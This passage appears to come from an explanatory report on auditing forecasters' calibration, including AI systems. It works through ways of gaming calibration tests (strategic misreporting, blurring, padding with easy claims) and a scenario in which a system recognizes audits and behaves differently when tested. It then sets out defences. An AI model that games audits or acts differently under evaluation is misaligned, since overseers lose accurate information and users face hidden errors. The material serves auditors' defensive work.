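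Suppose the pair is 60 to 70% and 70 to 80%. Let $A$ be the number of true claims in the lower band in excess of 70% of its claims, and $B$ the number by which the upper band falls short of 70%. One choice of odds that works is to state 65% with probability $B/(A+B)$ and 75% otherwise. If $y$ is 1 when the next claim is true and 0 when it is false, the expected change in $A^2+B^2$ is

$$\frac{B}{A+B}\,2A\,(y-0.7)\;-\;\frac{A}{A+B}\,2B\,(y-0.7)\;+\;(y-0.7)^2 = (y-0.7)^2$$

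The first two terms cancel whether the claim is true or false, so the rainmaker can't use the outcome to make the record steadily worse. The sum of the squares over all bands grows by less than 1 per claim on average, so after $n$ claims the expected excess or shortfall in any band is at most $\sqrt n$ claims. For 10,000 claims, that is 100, or 1% of the total.

Gupta and Ramdas prove that the forecaster does not need randomness if it can state a range, such as "65 to 75%", and the auditor scores whichever end is closer to the outcome. With ten bands and 1,000 claims, its calibration error is at most 6 points on any sequence of outcomes, and 5 of those points come from the width of the bands. An auditor who scores ranges should decide what number each range stands for before she knows the outcome.

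### Adding more tests

Such a forecaster can also pass an auditor's calibration checks within strata if it knows the strata. Perdomo and Recht describe one method, *defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005. The forecaster adds up its past errors, giving more weight to errors on claims that share features with the present one. It then states the confidence at which this weighted sum is zero. If there is no such confidence, it states 0% or 100%.

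If each claim belongs to at most $k$ of the listed strata, the method guarantees for every stratum that

$$|\text{gap in the stratum}| \times \text{its share of all claims} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 10,000 claims and $k=4$, the right-hand side is 0.02. The gap is then at most 4 percentage points in a stratum with half of the claims, but it could be 20 points in one with a tenth of them. Like approximate multicalibration, this bound gives rare strata little protection.

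This method needs no randomness, as long as the features don't jump when the confidence changes slightly. Oakes' sequence relies on such a jump, since the outcome flips when the forecast rises from 49.9% to 50%.

Later results extend beyond strata. V'yugin describes a theorem by Vovk and Shafer that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests. V'yugin also proves a limit on this: if the forecasts stay on a fixed grid, some sequences of outcomes force a lasting error. But the error he proves is only a quarter of the grid's spacing, or 2.5 percentage points for a forecaster who uses multiples of 10%.

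A forecaster can also game the test described earlier that uses bets against the system and lets an auditor look at results during the audit. *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows that if the gambler announces each bet before the forecaster states its probability, the forecaster can prevent the gambler's money from ever increasing, so the audit would never raise an alarm.

### A test that ignorance cannot pass

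Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, explain that these tests are all *prequential*, meaning that they use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass any prequential test that reliably accepts the true probabilities. Drawing the test at random from a set of prequential tests does not prevent this, because the forecaster can prepare for the whole set.

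Their own test is more demanding because the forecaster must provide a complete theory before the first outcome. The theory must give the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, which for 30 yes-or-no outcomes means more than a billion probabilities.

The tester starts with an infinite list of outcome sequences chosen so that every finite run of outcomes is the beginning of some sequence on the list. For each $k=1,2,3$ and so on, she assigns every listed sequence a match length. She makes these lengths long enough that the theory's probabilities of the real outcomes matching each sequence for its assigned length add up to at most $1/2^k$. She rejects the theory if the real sequence is not on the list but, for every $k$, matches some listed sequence for the required length. If the theory is true, the probability of rejection is zero. But for any random method of choosing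 theories, there are outcome sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail.

A version of the test can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, with a small risk of rejecting a true one. In principle, an auditor could get a complete theory from a language model by freezing it and asking for its forecast after any invented history. But the test guarantees only that some sequences of outcomes would make an ignorant forecaster fail, and those sequences may be very unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed expert will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they are not confident in recommending the test.

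Comparing several forecasters on the same outcomes is more practical. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks the outcomes for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, another gives 80% on half of the days and 20% on the rest, and both are calibrated. It rains on 80% of the days when the second forecaster says 80%. The first forecaster said 50% on those same days, so it fails this test even though it passes the ordinary calibration test.

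### Why a fixed batch is safer

All of these strategies rely on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. In an audit of a fixed batch with hidden outcomes, the system can't adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors. Suppose it knows nothing about the claims and its confidences average 60%. Its calibration gap is −40 points if all the claims are true and +60 points if all are false. Whatever the average, one of the two gaps is at least 50 points in size.

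A system therefore needs some information to pass a batch audit, but very little is enough. If its only information is that 70% of the claims are true, it can assign a probability of 70% to every claim and be calibrated with no resolution.

Feedback can still come from other sources. A forecasting system that searches the news will retrieve the outcomes of its earlier claims. A developer who adjusts a system after each published audit also gets feedback, but only once per audit.

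Even a well-informed forecaster may score better by misreporting if it learns whether each claim was true before forecasting the next. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with claims in blocks of three. The first is a coin toss, the second is known to be false and the third is known to be true. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic one also says 50% for the first claim. If that claim proves true, it says 50% for the second, and if it proves false, it says 50% for the third. Each block then contains one true and one false claim at 50%.

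| Forecaster, 300 blocks | Expected ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 points | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster has a perfect calibration record but twice the Brier score of an honest one. Haghtalab and colleagues found that ECE and nearly all the other calibration measures they examined reward this kind of misreporting. They propose scoring a random subset of the claims, so that the forecaster doesn't know which past errors it needs to offset. With a smoothed calibration measure, an honest forecaster then scores within a constant factor of the best possible strategy. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) reports that this remedy doesn't work for every measure, because U-calibration still rewards misreporting in two other ways.

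### Blurring without any feedback

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can also pass by being vague. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) uses a ten-day example in which the weather tends to stay the same from one day to the next. Three forecasters predict it differently, and the Brier scores below follow from their forecasts.

| Forecasts | Share of rainy days at each | Calibrated | Brier score |
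|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Exaggerated: 100% or 0% | 80% and 20% | No | 0.20 |

The exaggerating forecaster fails the calibration test but has a better Brier score than the blurring one, which passes. Jain and Perchet prove that over the long run, a calibrated forecaster can merge high and low probabilities into a single probability equal to their average, but can't make them more extreme.

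A forecaster can profit by merging cases with different probabilities into a single forecast. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever a client buys an asset, and the client buys whenever the analyst gives the asset at least a 60% chance of outperforming others. The true chance is 80% on half of the days and 40% on the other half. An honest analyst earns a commission on only half of the days, while one who says 60% every day earns it every day and is still perfectly calibrated, because 60% is the average of the true chances.

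### Padding with easy claims

A system that writes its own claims can hide overconfidence in the same way, by adding claims it knows to be true and stating them with less confidence than they deserve. Suppose it makes $n$ claims at confidence $c$ and only a share $a$ of them are true. If it adds $m$ certain truths at the same confidence, the whole set looks calibrated when $na+m=c(n+m)$, which gives

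$$m=\frac{n(c-a)}{1-c}$$

A forecaster that states 200 claims at 90% confidence but gets only 70% of them right can pass a calibration audit by adding 400 easy claims, also stated at 90%, that are all true. Of the 600 claims, 140 + 400 = 540 are then true, which is exactly 90%.

The table shows how many easy claims it takes to hide 20 points of overconfidence on 200 claims.

| Stated confidence | Share true | Easy claims needed |
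|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 200 |
| 90% | 70% | 400 |
| 95% | 75% | 800 |
| 99% | 79% | 4,000 |

Padding becomes expensive near certainty, and no amount of it can hide a false claim stated at 100%.

A model can pass a calibration audit by choosing easy claims, without randomness, feedback or any intention to deceive. A model that writes a biography will naturally include many facts that are easy to get right. In the biography audit by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek chose its own five claims about each person, so the results depend on how many easy ones it chose.

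### Training a system to predict its own accuracy

Developers can also train a system directly on the quality of its confidence estimates. To study what models learn from such training, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They then tested the models on categories of questions left out of the training data.

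Before training, the models' stated confidences had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy, defined as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a percentage but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activations.

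The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. It is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if the model puts all the probability on one option. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

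| Trained and tested on | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In the arithmetic result, the model appears to know its own errors, but the test questions were very similar to the training questions. The test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. On questions about science or medicine, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction came to consistency.

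On medical questions, Qwen never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower. Its predictions were therefore far too high for many of the questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option.

The training did not reward misreporting, since it penalized the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The models seem to have had no general way to detect errors they make consistently. But the effect on an audit is similar to that of gaming. If a developer trains a system on public exam questions and the auditor uses similar ones, the audit will overstate how well the system detects its confident errors elsewhere. The auditor should therefore use questions unlike anything in the training data.

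These were small models answering without written reasoning, so larger ones that reason at length may learn something more general. The theorems about ECE show that training on ECE alone would reward a language model for blurring or padding its claims, but they don't show that any model has learned to do so.

### How well the defences work

The padded set of 600 claims can serve as a test for each defence.

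*The auditor chooses the claims.* This stops the system from adding easy claims of its own. But if the auditor's list contains 400 claims that the system knows to be true, the system can state them at 90% to hide the same 200 weak ones. The auditor can prevent this by leaving out claims that nearly every system gets right, but the result then applies only to the harder claims.

If the auditor samples claims after the system has recorded its confidences, the system can't adjust them to suit the sample, and it doesn't know which errors it would have to offset. However, if the full set is padded with easy claims, a random sample will be too. Of 150 sampled claims, about 100 would be easy and about 135 would be true, which matches the stated confidence of 90%.

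*The auditor uses a proper scoring rule.* This works only if every system is scored on the same claims. The 200 weak claims alone have a Brier score of 0.25, and adding the 400 easy ones improves it to 0.09, so a system that chooses its own claims can improve its score by adding easy ones. On a fixed set of 600 claims, a system that assigns 100% to the easy claims and 70% to the others scores 0.07, which is 0.02 better than if it assigns 90% to all of them. But the auditor can't determine from a score of 0.09 whether the system is deliberately hiding the difference between the two kinds of claim or can't distinguish them.

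A good proper score does not prove that the knowledge is the system's own. Hart mentions a method from *Calibeating* (2022) for a forecaster who sees past outcomes and another forecaster's predictions. The method can guarantee a better score than the other forecaster's, by an amount equal to that forecaster's calibration error.

*The auditor uses strata that the system can't foresee.* Strata by topic are easy to foresee, and they don't increase the amount of padding the system needs. If the 200 weak claims are spread evenly over ten topics, the system can hide them with 40 easy claims in each topic, or 400 in all, as before. Strata that separate easy claims from hard ones are much more effective. The auditor could get a second model's confidence in each claim and group the claims by it, as in Feinberg and Stewart's test. If this separates the weak claims from the padding, 50 labels from the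 weak group are enough. The auditor would expect 45 true claims and find about 35, a shortfall that a calibrated system would have by chance less than once in 10,000 audits.

As with any strata, the auditor should write these down before labelling begins, but she should also keep them from the developer until the system has recorded its confidences. Once she publishes them, a developer can train for them, so the next audit needs new ones. This defence can miss misconceptions that the second model shares with the first, because the second model will be just as confident in the same false claims, and they will end up in the easy group.

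### If the system can recognize an audit

Every defence so far assumes that the system treats audited claims like any others. Suppose a system states every claim with 90% confidence. It recognizes 90% of an audit's claims, for example because they look like exam questions, and 90% of those are true. Only 70% of its other claims are true, including those it makes to users. The audit will find that 88% of the claims are true. An audit needs about 1,850 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point shortfall, as calculated earlier, although users face a 20-point error. If the system recognizes every audited claim, no number of labels will reveal the problem.

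The best protection is to draw the claims from real use, after the system has given its answers. There is then no test to recognize, because any answer might be in the sample. If privacy or cost rules this out, the auditor can ask the system the same questions twice, once as a test and once as a user would, and compare the confidences. This requires no labels, so she can do it for thousands of questions. A difference would show that the confidences in the test are not the ones users see. It would not prove that the system recognizes audits, since a change of wording alone can shift the confidences, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' trivia audit.
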